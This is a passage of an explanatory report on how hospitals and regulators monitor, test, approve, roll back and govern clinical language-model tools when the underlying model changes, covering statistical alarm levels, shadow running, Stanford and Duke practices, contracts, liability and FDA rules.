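Graded test cases come closer to measuring safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the vendor runs 200 sentinel cases through the whole discharge tool every day and 2% normally fail. The vendor should expect about 4 failures a day, but the count will vary by chance.

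A *control chart* plots the number of failures over time and marks the level at which someone should investigate. A common choice is three standard deviations above the average. Here the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2, so the alarm level is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 failures.

If nothing changes, the count will still reach 10 on about 0.7% of days, causing two or three false alarms a year. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the expected count is 10, and each day's run has about a 55% chance of triggering the alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 79% within two days and 91% within three.

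Smaller rises are much harder to detect. If the failure rate rises to 3%, 1.5 times the normal rate, the daily alarm goes off on only 8% of days and has a 45% chance of going off within a week. Counting failures over the whole week works better. The vendor would normally expect 28 failures in 1,400 runs, and an alarm set at 38 would have about a 75% chance of catching the 3% rate in a given week, with slightly fewer false alarms than the daily chart. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart also combines failures across days, but it can raise an alarm before the week ends. Each day it adds the number of failures minus a chosen level to a running total that never falls below zero, so small excesses build up.

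The calculation assumes that every case is equally likely to fail. In a fixed panel, the same four difficult cases might fail every day while the other 196 always pass. Seven failures would then be strong evidence of a change but would not trigger an alarm on the chart. The vendor should also check which cases fail, because new passes and new failures can cancel out in the count.

Alert thresholds based on overall accuracy can be far too loose. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends monitoring judge models by rerunning fixed cases and issuing an alert when performance deviates from its baseline by more than 5%. On the discharge panel, accuracy would have to fall from 98% to about 93% to trigger that alert, by which point failures would have risen from 4 to about 14 a day.

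Clinicians can't grade 200 drafts a day, so ordinary code or a judge model has to do most of the grading. With a judge model, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed. Rescoring the saved anchor set would show whether it has.

### When fewer alerts are bad news

The safety layer produces its own data, but a fall in its alerts does not necessarily mean the system has improved. In the earlier invented example, genuine alerts fell by two thirds after the model changed, while more errors reached doctors.

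A fall in alerts may mean that the checker has stopped working. For example, alerts about doses may fall to zero if the checker can't read the new model's tables. A rise in alerts is also ambiguous, because it can come from more errors, better detection or a harmless change in style.

The vendor needs to monitor whether the detector is working, separately from how many alerts it raises. If the detector used to extract eight doses from a typical draft and now extracts one, something has broken, regardless of the alert count.

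The vendor can also plant errors. Each day, software could copy 50 current drafts, change one dose in each copy and run the copies through the checker, keeping them separate from patient records. If the checker normally catches about 45 of the errors and one day catches only 20, it has become less sensitive. The copies have to come from current drafts because a checker that can't read the new model's tables may still work well on old drafts written in sentences. Tests with planted errors can show that a checker has got worse, but they can't measure its true miss rate.

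### Watching capabilities shared across tools

A hospital with dozens of AI tools can't easily run a separate programme like this for each one. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising the monitoring around capabilities that many tools share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts.

They argue that monitoring each task separately made sense for older medical AI. Developers trained a sepsis predictor for one task on data from particular hospitals, so its performance was bound to decline as patients began to differ from those in the data. A general language model is not trained for one clinical task or population, so its performance will not necessarily decline in this way. It can still vary with the prompt, the setting and how current the model's knowledge is. If several tools use the same model to summarise,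 a weakness in summarising may affect all of them.

Their example is a hospital that uses one model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each. The reports look insignificant until someone combines them and finds that the errors occur when the input is too long. Shortening the input fixes all three tools.

Pooling reports across tools makes it easier to distinguish a real increase from chance. Suppose three tools each normally get 4 such reports a month, and this month each gets 8. A single tool would get 8 or more by chance about one month in 20, but the three together would get 24 or more by chance only about one month in 700.

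Pooling can also hide a problem. If only the discharge tool goes from 4 reports to 8, the total rises from 12 to 16, which happens by chance about 16% of the time. This matters for tools with safety layers, because an update to a shared backend can break the checker in only one of the products that use it. Capability monitoring is a good way to find weaknesses in a shared model, but it can't replace measuring the residual error rate of each deployed configuration. Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to need individual monitoring.

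Automated measures and judge models would screen outputs frequently, and people would review the flagged cases. In the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) suggest a lighter scheme for smaller organisations, with simple sampling and manual review of summaries and core safeguards. Neither version reports a trial, and the hospital in the example is hypothetical. The researchers leave others to set the alarm thresholds and the frequency of checks.

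### Reviewing live drafts

Sentinel cases can't reveal problems that nobody anticipated, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of real drafts, including ones that the safety layer passed. They should compare each draft with the patient's record before seeing the layer's flags.

British Columbia's cancer registry uses a similar blind design to audit the language models that sort its pathology reports. According to *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024), experts classify the reports without knowing how the models classified them. The registry treats the audit as an equivalence trial, which resembles a non-inferiority test but must rule out a large difference in either direction.

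Random review gives the most trustworthy estimate of the residual error rate, but it is slow to detect a change. Suppose clinicians read 30 drafts a week, which takes about five and a half hours, and 1.2% contain a dangerous error that got past the layer. In a quarter they would read 390 drafts and find about five such errors. If the rate doubled, they would find about nine. An alarm set at ten errors would catch the doubling slightly less than half the time, and only after three months. Reviewing more drafts in the weeks after a known update would shorten the delay.

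*Overrides*, where clinicians edit or reject what the tool produces, take almost no effort to collect and cover every draft. But clinicians may edit more because they dislike a new model's style, or less because they have come to trust it too much. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) uses clinicians' feedback on a live system to study whether they accept its answers, and explicitly distinguishes acceptance from correctness. A clinician can accept a fluent summary that fails to mention that a blood thinner was stopped, and the log will show no override.

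Usage figures are even weaker evidence of safety, because rising use may mean that a tool is good or only that it is convenient. Duke's health system tracked how widely staff adopted Scout, a tool that searches patient records, but *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) did not include any re-evaluation of the tool's performance.

Incident reports can reveal harms that no test anticipated, but somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the tool and take the time to report it. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported because the missing information isn't there to notice. Reports can also arrive late. The report that led NEDA to take Tessa down came months after Cass had added the generative feature.

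## How health systems approve, release and reverse a model update

NEDA and Cass still disagree about whether the charity knew that Tessa was getting a generative feature. A hospital can avoid this kind of dispute by settling in advance who approves an update, who can stop it and how staff will work without the tool. There is much more advice than evidence on how to do this, and only a handful of large health systems have published detailed accounts. *Large language models in healthcare* reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine reported real clinical use and almost none documented model updates.

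### One update in 60 days

Suppose that a hospital discharging 100 patients a day uses the discharge tool, and the company behind the tool's model gives 60 days' notice of retirement, as Anthropic does. The hospital might handle the switch like this:

| Day | Step | Who decides | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Notice | The vendor passes on the notice; the tool's clinical owner confirms that it affects the hospital | Old and new versions, retirement date |
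| 4–5 | Sorting by risk | The safety lead | The category chosen, and why |
| 6–25 | Tests | The vendor runs them; the hospital's pharmacists review dangerous outputs | Both frozen configurations, the limits, all results |
| 26–28 | Approval for live data | The AI committee | The decision, any conditions and any dissent |
| 29–40 | Shadow running | The safety lead can stop it | Both versions' drafts and the reviewers' findings |
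| 41–50 | Limited release on one ward | The ward's senior doctor can stop it | Flags, edits, complaints, time spent |
| 51 | Full release | The AI committee | Time of the switch; model version on every draft |
| 52–60 | Close review while the old model still works | The safety lead can switch back | Errors found, and the decision to stay or go back |
| 90 | Later review | The AI committee | What the tests missed, and new cases for the test suite |

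The clinical owner is a senior doctor who is accountable for the tool. The safety lead is a clinician with the authority to suspend it. The committee consists of doctors, pharmacists, IT staff and lawyers.

The schedule has very little slack. If the new version fails its tests on day 25 and the vendor takes two weeks to repair it, full release moves to day 65, five days after the old model is withdrawn. The hospital would have to shorten the later steps or do without the tool. A committee that meets monthly would meet only twice in this period, so someone needs the authority to make decisions between meetings.

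First approvals take much longer than this. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* reports that Duke's security, compliance and clinical oversight reviews of Scout, its record-search tool, ran from January to 27 April 2026. A hospital can't repeat all of that within 60 days and usually doesn't need to, but it does need to know beforehand which parts it must redo for a new model.

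### Sorting the change

How much validation to repeat after a model update depends on how much harm the tool could do and on what has changed. Most published schemes deal only with harm. A 2026 framework in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* sorts uses of language models into four risk tiers, which are low, moderate, high and critical. Summarising records for a clinician is moderate-risk and calls for clinician review, training and audits. Writing discharge summaries is high-risk, for which the framework adds formal clinical validation, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring and change control for model updates. Critical uses, such as autonomous prescribing, should stay out of routine care without much stronger evidence and regulatory approval.

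*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* has three tiers, based on how bad an error would be and whether staff could reverse the decision, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. This seems right, because a missed blood thinner does the same damage whichever model the tool uses. A vendor therefore can't move the discharge tool into a lower tier by giving it a better backend.

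Tiers like these are a good guide to how carefully a hospital should test, but they don't show how much of the old evidence a particular change undermines. They can also leave gaps. If one backend serves both a record summariser and the discharge tool, a hospital that reserved change control for high-risk uses would test the new model only in the discharge tool. Doctors could then write discharge plans from summaries produced by a tool nobody had retested.

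A hospital therefore needs to sort changes as well as uses. For the discharge tool, the categories might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The same model moves to new servers | The sentinel panel, then the regression suite if the answers shift |
| The vendor rewords one instruction | The regression suite, with extra cases that the instruction affects |
| A new model from the same developer | All tests of the drafts, the checker's calibration, shadow running, limited release |
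| A new model from another supplier | The same, plus privacy, security and contract review |
| The tool sends summaries without a doctor's signature | Everything, as for a new tool |

### Whether a new backend can ever need only a partial test

*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published criterion for a shorter test. The paper proposes a framework for testing AI dietary advice, under which partial revalidation is defensible only if the change "is isolated and cannot alter clinical decision logic". The framework lists model changes among those that require repeating the affected stages of testing, or the full process if the risks change. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, but the criterion is useful well beyond nutrition.

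Replacing the language model in the discharge tool isn't an isolated change, because a new model usually needs a reworked prompt and may write in a format that the checker can't parse. It also alters the clinical logic, since the model selects which of a patient's medicines, results and warnings to mention.

UpDoc's insulin app is a harder case because a new language model can't change the dose calculation but can still supply it with the wrong facts. The vendor could reasonably reuse its tests of the calculation, but it would have to repeat every test of how the model collects facts and relays instructions.

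The criterion requires that a change cannot affect decisions. The vendor has to show this from the system's design, because good test results can only show that the change rarely affects them. Replacing a backend whose output reaches a clinical decision would almost certainly fail the criterion, but replacing a model that only writes the subject lines of internal emails could probably meet it if no other software reads them.

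The criterion doesn't require a hospital to repeat every test when the model changes. The hospital can keep its evidence for fixed rules and security controls, and spend its time on the parts that handle the new model's output. One objection is that the criterion is still too strict, because hospitals facing months of work for every new model may stay on older, less safe ones until the last day, then switch in a hurry. Keeping the existing evidence reduces that work. Xu and colleagues also want the list of changes that qualify for a partial test settled beforehand, which makes it harder to classify an inconvenient update as minor.

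### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the new version works on live cases while staff keep using the old one's output. During the 12 days in the schedule, the new version would write about 1,200 drafts that no doctor on the wards would see. Software can compare the drugs and doses in every draft with the patient's medication list. Pharmacists can then read the drafts where the two versions disagree about a medicine, plus a random sample of the rest.

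Live cases can expose problems that saved cases don't, such as slow responses on a busy Monday or blood results that arrive after the draft. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Time for Pathology AI* that, for AI that reads tissue slides, shadow running can measure accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability and speed. It can't show whether the tool saves time, changes clinicians' decisions or helps patients, because nobody acts on the tool's output. Similarly, for discharge summaries, shadow running can count the new version's flags but can't show whether they are so frequent that doctors would ignore them.

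Shadow testing also works badly for conversations. A patient using a therapy chatbot replies to the live version, so after the first message the shadow version is answering someone who never saw its previous reply. Testers can compare single replies, but they can't learn how the conversation would have gone with the new version.

Before shadow running starts, privacy agreements must cover sending real patients' data to a second model, possibly from a new supplier. Reviewers also need a way to alert the ward the same day if the shadow draft mentions something important that the live draft omits, such as a stopped blood thinner. The ward can't see the shadow draft, and it would be indefensible to hold such a finding for the report.

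### Limited release

Next, the health system gives the new version to a few users. If the trial ward discharges 10 patients a day, it will produce 100 summaries in 10 days. Even if none contained a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Staff on a ward this size would have almost no chance of noticing the rise in dangerous errors from 1.2% to 1.7% in the earlier invented example.

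A limited release is much better at finding problems in how people use the update. The hospital can see whether doctors understand the new layout, how long they take to sign and which flags they dismiss. It should choose a ward with fairly typical patients, and perhaps a second with unusual ones, rather than rely on volunteers, because volunteers who like new technology will tolerate many faults.

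The hospital also needs a rule for when to stop. Xu and colleagues propose that after one credible severe failure that nothing else would reliably have caught, the hospital should restrict that use, find the cause and test again, whatever the average score. This rule is sensible for the trial ward because a doctor who finds a lethal dose in a draft shouldn't have to wait for a statistically significant number of similar errors before the hospital acts.

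Griot et al. report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that clinicians using their assistant gave less feedback in routine use than in the pilot. A fall in complaints after full release is therefore weak evidence that the remaining problems have gone.

### Going back

If the new version turns out to be dangerous, the hospital can return to the old one, a step called a *rollback*. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical discharge-summary tool whose accuracy has fallen below its 95% minimum. The clinical informatics director returns it to version 2.0, using either the hospital's own version control or a process set out in the vendor's contract, while engineers repair version 2.1. If the product doesn't allow a rollback, staff pause the tool and work by hand.

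In the example, the director blames the fall on a change in the hospital's note template, and version 2.0 will receive the new template too. Unless somebody has checked that version 2.0 handles that template better, rolling back may fix nothing. Rolling back helps when the update caused the problem, but if a change in the hospital's data caused it, switching the tool off is safer until someone has tested a repair.

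A rollback also has to restore the whole configuration, because returning to the old model but keeping the new prompt and the checker's new threshold would create an untested combination. The simplest protection is to save each approved configuration as one package and practise restoring it before the release.

Rolling back the model can't correct summaries that doctors have already signed. In the nine days between full release and the old model's retirement, the hospital would send out about 900 summaries. At the invented error rate of 1.7%, about 15 would contain a dangerous error, compared with 11 under the old version. Finding those 15 by rereading all 900 would take about 165 hours. If staff find from the logs that the new version mainly omits stopped drugs, they can start with the patients whose doctors stopped a drug, which is far quicker.

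After day 60, the hospital can no longer return to the old model. If the new version fails, the hospital can only switch to another model it has already tested or stop using the tool. Keeping a tested spare from a second supplier means that every test, calibration and contract has to cover both models. This is probably not worth the money for a discharge tool, but it may be for a service that patients rely on at night, when no clinician could take over.

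Most hospitals will therefore need a plan for switching the system off. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommended a plan for safely removing any AI system that starts to fail, and for using the same plan if technical support ends, for example because the supplier goes out of business. A retired backend fits that description. The plan has to cover staffing as well as software. If writing a summary by hand takes 15 minutes longer than correcting a draft, 100 discharges a day will need 25 extra hours of doctors' time. A hospital that has already cut those hours from the rota will struggle to go back to writing summaries by hand.

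### What Stanford does

Stanford Health Care has published the clearest rule for handling new models. Its ChatEHR system gives language models access to patients' records. Some of its uses are "automations", each of which applies a fixed prompt to fixed kinds of data for one task, such as finding patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care. Every new automation gets its own test cases, with answers checked by clinicians (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Whenever a developer updates or retires a model, the team reruns those tests and uses the results to decide how to update or replace the model.

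Shah and colleagues call their infrastructure "model-agnostic", meaning that they can match each task with a suitable model. They rerun the tests when they change models, so they don't assume that accuracy carries over from one to another. The paper is good evidence that a hospital can run such a process, but not that the process catches dangerous updates, because it doesn't report the results of any particular switch.

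The test cases also change with use. Clinicians record whether they agree with an automation's output, and the team adds those judgments to the test set. Staff periodically re-extract some of the test patients' records to see whether the data have changed, which would help with the note-template problem in Cao and colleagues' example.

ChatEHR's chat window is harder to test because clinicians can ask it anything. Shah and colleagues identified 849 clusters of medical tasks in its logs and concluded that fixed benchmarks weren't enough. They instead sampled a tenth of conversations and had a language model check summaries against the records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary after launch, similar to the 2.49 in the pilot. Taking the same measurement before and after a model change could serve as a rough safety check, as long as the checking model stayed the same.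 User ratings would add less, since only about 5% of users gave any.

The first release of the chat window was gradual, growing from 15 users in January 2025 to 150 by June. The team took its findings to Stanford's executives in August, and the chat window opened to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September. It had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

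*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford that specify the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and what that person must do if a measure changes. Without a named person and a required response, a problem can show on a dashboard for months while everybody assumes that somebody else is handling it.

### What Duke does

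Clinicians at Duke can write their own prompts for Scout and save them as SmartTasks. Duke requires more evidence as more people use a SmartTask. A clinician can use a personal one without further approval but must check every output. Before it can be shared with up to about five users, a local team must show a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. For up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety, and send the results to Duke's central innovation team. SmartTasks approved for everyone undergo continuing automated checks and audits by a judge model, and major findings go to the governance group. By August 2026, clinicians had saved 752 SmartTasks, of which only two had been approved for everyone.

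These thresholds are reasonable for trying out a prompt but are weak evidence of safety. With five patients, a rate above 85% requires five successes, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. Even thirty successes in thirty patients are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Duke's team acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

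The logs are the strongest part of the system for handling updates. Each SmartTask has an identifier, and Duke logs every use of it with the response, the cited evidence and any feedback. Staff can therefore re-evaluate a task after a model change and find the users a defect may have affected. The security review also led Duke to copy the logs to a separate system so that others can verify them independently.

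Two defects that Duke found in spring 2026 show how a fix can depend on the underlying model. The first was a timing fault that could, in rare cases, have let Scout answer without supporting evidence. Engineers moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and now run two regression tests before every deployment. In the second, the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. No faulty output from the task where this happened had entered a patient's chart. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, first in that task and eventually in the instructions for all of Scout. A new model may follow this instruction less faithfully, so the cases that exposed the error belong in the test suite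 for every later update.

Stanford and Duke are unusual because they built these tools themselves. They can read every log and choose when to move to a new model, as long as they do so before the provider retires the old one. A hospital that buys its discharge tool has to get that access and control from the vendor.

### Guidance and safety rules

The advice for other hospitals is mostly general. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers seven areas, including governance, continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. Each hospital has to work out for itself how to apply the guidance when a vendor changes the model.

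England has firmer rules. Two mandatory NHS standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, require each side to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. Both must also apply this process when they modify or update a live system. The rules work well for a planned change of backend but poorly for an unannounced one, because neither the vendor nor the hospital knows there is anything to assess.

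ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to 24x7. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that hospitals should decide who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit and judging that it is safe to restart. It makes sense to let many people override the tool, somebody on every shift suspend it, and very few people judge that it is safe to restart. An unnecessary suspension leaves staff with some hours of typing, whereas a premature restart can harm patients.

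Schabacker also doubted that requiring a human check offers much protection by itself. A hospital has to know what the reviewer should look for and how often reviewers catch serious errors. After an update, doctors who learned to catch the old model's wrong doses may not look for the new model's omissions.

ECRI has a contract with FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and is looking for US hospitals to take part. It has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun receiving reports. Schabacker gave no timetable for the FDA work, so hospitals can't rely on it for a model change this winter.

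### What to put in the contract

If the model provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a vendor cannot keep a promise to give the hospital 90 days unless it runs the model itself or has bought longer access. A more useful clause would require the vendor to forward any retirement notice within two working days and to name the exact replacement as soon as it has chosen one. The contract should also cover changes to prompts, retrieval and the safety layer, and require the vendor to pin the model version where available.

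The hospital needs access to both configurations so it can test the new version while the old one still works. It also needs permission to run its own cases through both and keep the results. The logs should record the model version, prompt version and checker result for every draft. Without the model version, staff can't work out which patients received summaries from a faulty model.

A right to refuse an update is useful only until the provider retires the old model, so the contract has to cover what happens next. It could, for instance, let the hospital suspend the tool without paying for it, keep its logs, and leave the contract if the vendor can't supply a version that passes the agreed tests. Few vendors will like that clause, and a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it.

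Health systems need to review data terms whenever the supplier changes. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, recommends strict agreements that outside model hosts won't retain patient data or train on it. It also recommends ongoing performance checks, because model versions change. Both recommendations apply to shadow running as well as full use.

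Hospitals are still working out what to expect from vendors after a tool goes live. Dyrda (2026) interviewed two chief medical information officers about this for *‘AI is a living organism’*: Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Community Physicians.

### What a small hospital can test

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may cost too much for health systems with few resources. Testing an update is also difficult for a small hospital. A hospital that discharges 10 patients a day has only 600 discharges during a 60-day notice period. If doctors stop a blood thinner for 2% of those patients, the hospital will have about 12 cases in which to check whether the new model mentions that the drug was stopped.

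Sharing the testing among hospitals makes it more practical to look for rare errors. Reviewing 3,000 summaries takes about 550 hours, but if 20 hospitals divided the work, each would spend less than 30. Together they could also afford independent reviewers, which would be better than relying entirely on the vendor.

Local testing is useful because hospitals differ in ways that affect how a language model performs. One hospital may write notes in a different template, use its own abbreviations or list medicines by brand name. A new model could pass 3,000 shared cases and still misread every medication list at one site. Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a product, whether those hospitals are comparable and whether an independent assessment exists.

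These arguments concern different kinds of failure, so a small hospital could rely on shared tests for rare dangers and spend about nine hours reviewing 50 of its own cases for local faults. If a local fault spoils 10% of drafts, 50 cases have a 99.5% chance of including at least one spoiled draft. If it spoils 1%, the chance is only about 40%. Fifty cases can show whether the new model can read the hospital's notes, but they can't establish that it is safe.

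The arrangement works only if the shared tests cover the configuration the hospital actually uses. If the hospital uses an older prompt or has turned off one of the checks, the other 19 hospitals' results may not apply to it. A hospital that can't confirm the match, and can't review even 50 cases, should probably leave the tool off until someone can do one or the other.

### Who is responsible for harm

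On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The association argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the association also challenges vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses determine which party to a contract pays when somebody sues.

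The AMA presents the framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The AMA also represents doctors, who have an interest in sharing the blame. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported two weeks later that doctors were seeking protection from liability. The framework is a professional body's position and doesn't change the law.

The argument is nonetheless persuasive for model updates. A doctor who signs a discharge summary can check the doses against the chart, but can't know that the backend changed overnight or that the checker now misses most omissions. The vendor knows about the change, or should, and is best placed to test it. The hospital decides whether to release the new version and whether to tell its doctors what to look for. If the contract makes the hospital pay for every error, the vendor has less reason to test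 carefully, and a hospital without access to both versions would be paying for errors caused by a change it couldn't check.

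## What regulators require when the underlying model changes

Regulators can impose duties on every vendor, while a contract binds only the companies that sign it. But the main regulatory duties apply only to medical devices, and many of the tools hospitals use for documentation probably aren't devices under US law.

### Which tools count as medical devices

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded several kinds of software, including administrative tools, general wellness products and many electronic records. It also excludes software that advises health professionals, if the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professionals can check the basis of the advice themselves. That last exclusion doesn't cover advice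 to patients.

FDA judges each product by its claims and functions, but typical tools would probably fall on these sides of the line:

| Tool | US medical device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge tool that drafts summaries | Probably not | It writes documents that a doctor checks and signs |
| Checker that compares a dose with the medication list | Probably not | It advises a doctor, who can see both figures |
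| Chatbot sold to treat depression | Yes | It treats a disease and talks directly to patients |
| Chatbot sold to help people relax | Probably not | Its maker doesn't claim to treat a disease |
| UpDoc's insulin app | Yes | It tells patients what dose to take |

If the discharge tool isn't a medical device, its vendor can replace the language model without any FDA review, even if the new one performs badly. The main protection is then the hospital's own tests and its contract with the vendor.

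A new model can also make a tool's regulatory status less clear. Suppose the old model copied the doctor's plan into the summary, while the new one adds "consider restarting apixaban at 2.5 mg". The vendor's description is the same, but the doctor now gets a treatment recommendation, perhaps without the reasons for it.

FDA has not settled which generative AI functions are medical devices. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that FDA's latest paper on the subject doesn't explain this. The American Hospital Association has asked FDA to clarify its guidance and update it for generative AI. It also wants FDA to make permanent its flexible treatment of decision-support software that gives only one recommendation. Permanent flexibility would make useful tools easier to buy, but hospitals would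 have to check more model updates without FDA's help.

### When a software change needs a new US submission

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An FDA regulation requires a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use. The maker decides whether a change requires a new 510(k) and keeps a record of its reasoning, which FDA may later inspect.

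Under FDA's nonbinding 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker should generally submit a new 510(k) if the change could introduce a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control, or could significantly affect performance that the intended use depends on. The maker first decides this before testing the change, and should reconsider if the test results are unexpected.

A chatbot that treats depression would almost certainly need a new submission if its language model changed, because the model writes every reply. The need is less clear for an insulin app with a fixed protocol. If patients confirm each glucose reading before the app calculates a dose, its maker could argue that this step controls the risk of a misheard number. The argument is weaker for symptoms, because the app can't ask a patient to confirm a symptom the model missed.

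The old model may also be retired before FDA decides on a new submission. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering its questions. A maker that waited for Anthropic's 60-day retirement notice would lose the old model before FDA's target date, even if it skipped testing and submitted the day the notice came. Six months' notice would be just about enough if testing took two months and FDA had few questions.

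Unannounced changes are a bigger problem for these rules. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under FDA's quality management regulation, design changes are what trigger new verification after a device's release. A generative AI device's behaviour can change without a design change. If a model provider alters its filters without notice, the device maker hasn't changed its design and may not know there is anything to verify.

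### Predetermined change control plans

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) is the main legal way to avoid repeated submissions. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. According to Covington, FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, before it had explicit authority from Congress. Congress granted that authority by statute in December 2022. Unlike the statute, FDA's detailed guidance on what to put in a plan for an AI device is not legally binding, but makers have good reason to follow it.

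A plan has three parts. The right-hand column below imagines a plan for a hypothetical app that messages patients after they leave hospital and tells them whether to seek urgent help:

| Part | What it contains | What the maker might write about a new backend |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and their limits | A later language model may replace the current one; the patients, purpose and rules for urgent cases stay the same |
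| Modification protocol | Data, tests, pass marks and release steps | Both versions run on the same withheld cases; the new one must recognise all 600 emergencies and stay within set margins for each patient group; the checker is recalibrated |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the maker will control the risks | The new model might miss emergencies, send too many people to hospital or write in a format the checker can't read; each risk has its own test |

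Even before a new model exists, a maker can describe the tests that the model must pass. At a public FDA meeting in 2024, the founder of Innolitics compared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". On this view, FDA authorises a procedure and a set of limits, so it hardly matters which model the maker uses.

The objection to allowing "any later model that passes" is that FDA's guidance calls for a small number of specific changes. A manufacturer planning to retrain a conventional X-ray classifier on more images knows the design and the new data, and has a fair idea of what could go wrong. A manufacturer that rents its language model knows none of this about a successor two generations away, and its impact assessment can cover only the risks that someone thought of.

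The discharge tool shows how much this could matter, although it may not be a device. Its old backend mostly made wrong-dose errors, so a plan written at the time might have tested only doses. The new backend made fewer wrong-dose errors but more omissions, so it would have easily passed such a test. A protocol in which clinicians counted every dangerous error in a random sample would have been much more likely to reveal the problem. Pre-approved tests therefore need to be able to find failures that their designers didn't expect.

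A PCCP looks most workable where the model does a narrow task with answers that testers can check, such as turning speech into a glucose reading, and much harder to justify where the model composes medical advice.

A PCCP cannot authorise an unannounced change in the backend, because its protocol requires testing before release, so the maker still has to pin its model. The maker should also compare each new version with the one FDA originally cleared, to guard against bio-creep.

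### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. It therefore sets no rules for device makers and gives them no protection.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance may take some time. Covington notes that FDA published its earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance took several more years.

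The FDA starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor." The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, according to Innolitics, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high, even though it is also only information.

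FDA would judge conversations by how they realistically unfold, because a chat that begins with general information can end by telling a patient what to do. Changing the underlying model could cause the same shift. If the old model explained what causes chest pain and the new one tells patients to stay at home, the product has moved up the grid even though its label hasn't changed. The maker would have to compare whole conversations from both models to notice.

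### Testing the device again after a change

FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device, so exam scores reported by the model's developer wouldn't be enough, and neither would results from testing the safety layer with a different language model.

The evaluation would begin with *benchmarking*, which means running the device through large sets of non-clinical tests. Innolitics lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within the intended use and giving consistent answers when testers reword a question. FDA could fail a device for sending everybody to hospital as well as for missing emergencies, and for refusing reasonable requests as well as for answering dangerous ones.

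Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real patients, so FDA also describes ways to confirm benchmark results clinically. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists these as tests on past patients' data, shadow running, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. FDA doesn't suggest that every device would need a prospective study.

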